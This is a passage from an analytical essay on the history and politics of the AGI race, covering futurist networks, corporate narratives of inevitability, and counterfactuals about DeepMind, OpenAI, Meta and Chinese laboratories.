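National rivalry became important later. Alex Karp, the head of the defence software company Palantir, and his co-author Nicholas Zamiska acknowledge that the risks of AI have never been greater, but argue that "we must not shy away from building sharp tools", in a passage quoted by Naked Punch. Gubrud had predicted in 1997 that states would reason this way. Rivalry helps explain why governments hesitate to stop the companies, but it played no visible part in the founding of DeepMind or OpenAI. It is also partly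 connected to the network, because Peter Thiel co-founded Palantir.

### AGI as a corporate story

Other critics ask what companies gain by talking about AGI, whatever those companies believe. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines two essays as examples of a sociotechnical imaginary, Jasanoff and Kim's term for a shared picture of the future. One is Sam Altman's "The Intelligence Age" (2024), which describes how people learned to "melt sand", add impurities, make computer chips and end up with AI. This account makes AI appear to follow naturally from thousands of years of discovery. It leaves out the particular companies, investors and decisions involved, which hides the possibility that someone could have decided otherwise.

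Portraying AGI as inevitable gives executives authority. If AGI is coming anyway, the public can only ask who should build it and how to prepare, and the companies seem best qualified to answer. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, connects this portrayal to funding, including OpenAI's grants for controlling superhuman AI and a similar British programme. But funders could also be responding to how fast the models have improved. Close reading can show how the story is told, but evidence that it persuaded anyone must come from other sources, such as ministers' papers or interviews with grant-makers.

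*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) studies the language of AI executives and finds a broader belief that technology drives history and solves problems better than anything else can. It treats transhumanism and effective accelerationism as two expressions of this belief. Longtermism can support it, by making AGI seem necessary for humanity's future, or oppose it, by drawing attention to the danger of extinction. Torres, by contrast, thinks everything else in the bundle is "downstream from Extropianism". If the belief is broader and older than Extropianism, executives could have absorbed it from business culture rather than from the Extropians' email list. Torres does suggest that the deeper roots are in capitalism and in Francis Bacon's ideas about mastering nature.

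Belsunces Gonçalves stresses that AGI has become the industry's guiding goal without an agreed meaning. In 2023, for example, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that language models were already AGI. Because the term is unsettled, a company can raise money for AGI while its investors, engineers and regulators each have a different machine in mind, and nobody can easily prove that the company has failed.

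The journalist Will Douglas Heaven went further in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2025, calling AGI "the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time". He compared belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory because it promises salvation and is flexible enough to persist when predictions fail. The comparison relied partly on doubt that anyone could build such a machine. That doubt has become harder to defend, because AI systems have since done original mathematical research and now write much of the code at the companies that develop them. This progress does not undermine the argument about authority, since a company can use a prediction to gain power whether or not the prediction is correct, and will probably gain more if it is.

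### What might have happened without the futurists

The causal claim can be tested by asking what would have happened without the network, starting with DeepMind. Without Thiel's circle, its founders would probably have struggled to raise money in 2010. Horizons Ventures, from outside the circle, also invested, but only after Thiel's Founders Fund had done so, which may have reassured others. By December 2012, the market had changed. Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu were among the bidders in the auction of Geoffrey Hinton's company, which, like DeepMind in 2010, had no product.

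Suppose there was a 25% chance each year after 2010 that another backer would fund a similar laboratory. The average wait would then be four years, and the chance that nobody had done so after five years would be 0.75^5, or about 24%. The true annual chance was probably lower than 25% before the end of 2012 and higher afterwards. On these assumptions, the futurists brought the first well-funded AGI company forward by a few years. They may also have affected its character, because a later founder might not have shared Legg's worries or asked Google for an ethics board.

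The network's role looks larger when OpenAI is compared with Google. In 2017 Google researchers working mainly on translation invented the transformer, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT, and nothing suggests they needed transhumanism for that. By 2021 Google had its own conversational model, LaMDA, but it held back from a general release. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google then hurried to compete. The technology would therefore probably have existed without OpenAI, but the public race might have started later. How much later depends on whether another start-up would have taken the same risk.

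Meta's pursuit of AGI suggests that competition is enough to make a large company adopt the goal once others have made it look achievable. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist for many years, dismissed fears of an AI takeover, and in 2014 Mark Zuckerberg had seemed no more excited by AI than by virtual reality. In January 2024 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would build general intelligence, and in 2025 he set up a superintelligence laboratory, partly by hiring researchers from OpenAI. This does not show that Meta would have pursued AGI if other companies had not done so first. Meta also has ties to the futurist network, since Thiel was its first outside investor and sat on its board until 2022, and Andreessen is still a director. No evidence has emerged that either man persuaded Zuckerberg to pursue AGI.

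Chinese laboratories have fewer known ties to transhumanist networks. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek in 2023, has said its goal is AGI. He funded the company through his hedge fund and complained that venture capitalists wanted quick returns, a problem much like the one DeepMind's founders had faced. The fund had reportedly bought about 10,000 advanced chips before ChatGPT came out, so Liang's interest was not just a reaction to its success. In 2025 the head of Alibaba also said AGI was his company's main objective. People can evidently finance and pursue AGI without effective altruist donors or a Singularity Summit.

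But Chinese researchers read American papers, used American models and heard American companies talk about AGI, so they may have borrowed the goal. Anthropologists call this difficulty Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who pointed out in the 1880s that two societies may share a custom because one copied it from the other. DeepSeek and Alibaba show that the race can now continue without the futurists, but DeepMind had already been working on AGI for thirteen years when DeepSeek opened, so these examples can't show whether anyone in China would have started the race.
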